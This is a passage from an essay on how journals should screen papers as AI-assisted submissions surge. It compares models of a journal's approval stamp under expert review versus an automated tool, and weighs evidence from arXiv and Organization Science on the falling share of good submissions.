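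Fourie instead lets expert reviewers be perfect but able to reach only a quarter of the papers. The journal either rejects the rest unread or runs them through a tool that approves 75% of good papers and 20% of bad ones. Readers can't tell which route an approved paper took. The value of approval is the difference between the share of good papers among those with the journal's stamp and the share among those without it. Here is the calculation for 100 papers:

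| | Good papers with the stamp | Bad papers with the stamp | Share good with the stamp | Share good without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **20 good, reject unread** | 5 | 0 | 100% | 16% | 84 points |
| **20 good, use the tool** | 16.25 | 12 | 58% | 5% | 52 points |
| **60 good, reject unread** | 15 | 0 | 100% | 53% | 47 points |
| **60 good, use the tool** | 48.75 | 6 | 89% | 25% | 64 points |

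The two policies make the stamp equally valuable when 41% of papers are good. Rejecting papers unread makes it more valuable when the share is lower, and using the tool makes it more valuable when the share is higher.

This result assumes that no rejected paper is ever stamped. In the study of three medical journals described earlier, other journals later published 80% of the rejected papers, so the unstamped pool would be smaller and probably weaker than the model assumes. The comparison would also no longer apply if a journal told readers which papers experts had reviewed. Fourie doesn't treat the value of the stamp as the journal's goal, and an editor who minimises the losses in the running example might choose differently.

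The tool may become less accurate once authors have access to it. Fourie lets authors run it themselves and pay to fix whatever it would flag, without improving the research. If some authors with flagged papers pay and others don't, the value of the stamp must equal any fee for displaying it plus the cost of the fix divided by the chance that a paper goes to the tool. With no fee, a fix costing 0.3 and a 75% chance of going to the tool, the stamp must be worth 0.3/0.75 = 0.4, or 40 points. If fixing is cheap enough, everyone does it and the tool approves everything. Rejecting unread papers then gives the more valuable stamp whenever fewer than half of the papers are good. An editor who adopts such a tool should therefore keep checking it against reviewers' decisions after authors learn about it.

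The two models address different situations, so they don't really contradict each other. Hakobyan holds the pool of papers fixed and lets review deteriorate, while Fourie keeps review perfect and varies the share of good papers. A journal whose reviewers still read carefully but whose submissions are getting worse is closer to Fourie's case. If the journal's main problem is reports that no person wrote, Hakobyan's argument for detection applies, though the case for a looser standard is weaker if leniency brings in more bad papers.

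### What the surge in submissions shows

Monthly submissions to arXiv, a server where researchers post papers before peer review, roughly doubled in eight years, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024. They roughly doubled again in the next two years, to 40,363 in September 2026, according to *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026). On October 1, 2026, arXiv tightened its limit on submissions per person as a stopgap. It still received about 42,000 papers that month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

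These figures show that researchers are producing, or at least posting, more papers. They are weak evidence of a journal's share of good papers, because no editor judges a preprint's quality before it is posted and many preprints may never be submitted to a journal.

Closer evidence comes from the management journal *Organization Science*. *More Versus Better* (Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) found that the journal received 42% more submissions in January 2024 to November 2025 than in January 2022 to November 2023, and used Pangram to score the abstracts for AI-written text. Submissions with little or no AI text fell, so those with more of it account for the whole increase. AI writing also rose more at universities whose publishing had shifted after an influential list of journals appeared in 2005. This fits the submission rule, since a larger reward for publishing makes it more attractive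 to submit a paper that is unlikely to be accepted.

The same study found that readability scores were 1.28 standard deviations lower in January 2026 than in January 2021. These scores measure prose, and a sound paper can be hard to read, so editorial decisions are more informative. The Organization Science AI Task Force writes in *More Versus Better, Part III* that AI-written papers are "overwhelmingly desk-rejected". The Brighter Side's *AI is flooding peer review* reports that after ChatGPT's release, the journal invited revisions of 11.9% of papers with at most 15% AI text and 3.2% of papers with 70% or more.

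To see what this could mean for the cutoff, add 42% more papers to the running example under three assumptions.

| Quality of the 420 extra papers | Share of all papers that are good | Best cutoff c* |
|---|---|---|
| Same mix as before | 20% | −0.41 |
| Good 27% as often as the others (3.2/11.9) | 15.7% | −0.11 |
| All bad | 14.1% | +0.02 |

Using the middle row means assuming that the editors' decisions were correct. Editors who dislike the style of AI text would produce the same gap in invitations even if the research were equally good. Heavy users of AI may also differ from other authors in experience or training, so the gap doesn't show that using AI made their papers worse. WashU's *Analysis reveals AI’s impact on research, journals* (2026) also reports that manuscripts with very low AI scores were the most likely to be published in any journal. That result reflects other editors' decisions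 too, but those editors may share the same dislike, and recent papers have had less time to be published.

The share of good papers among those submitted to *Organization Science* has probably fallen, but the evidence doesn't show by how much. To measure the fall, the journal would need to audit its desk-rejected papers, as IJCAI did. The reviewers would also need to judge papers from before 2023 by the same standard, since otherwise a change in their taste would look like a change in the submissions.
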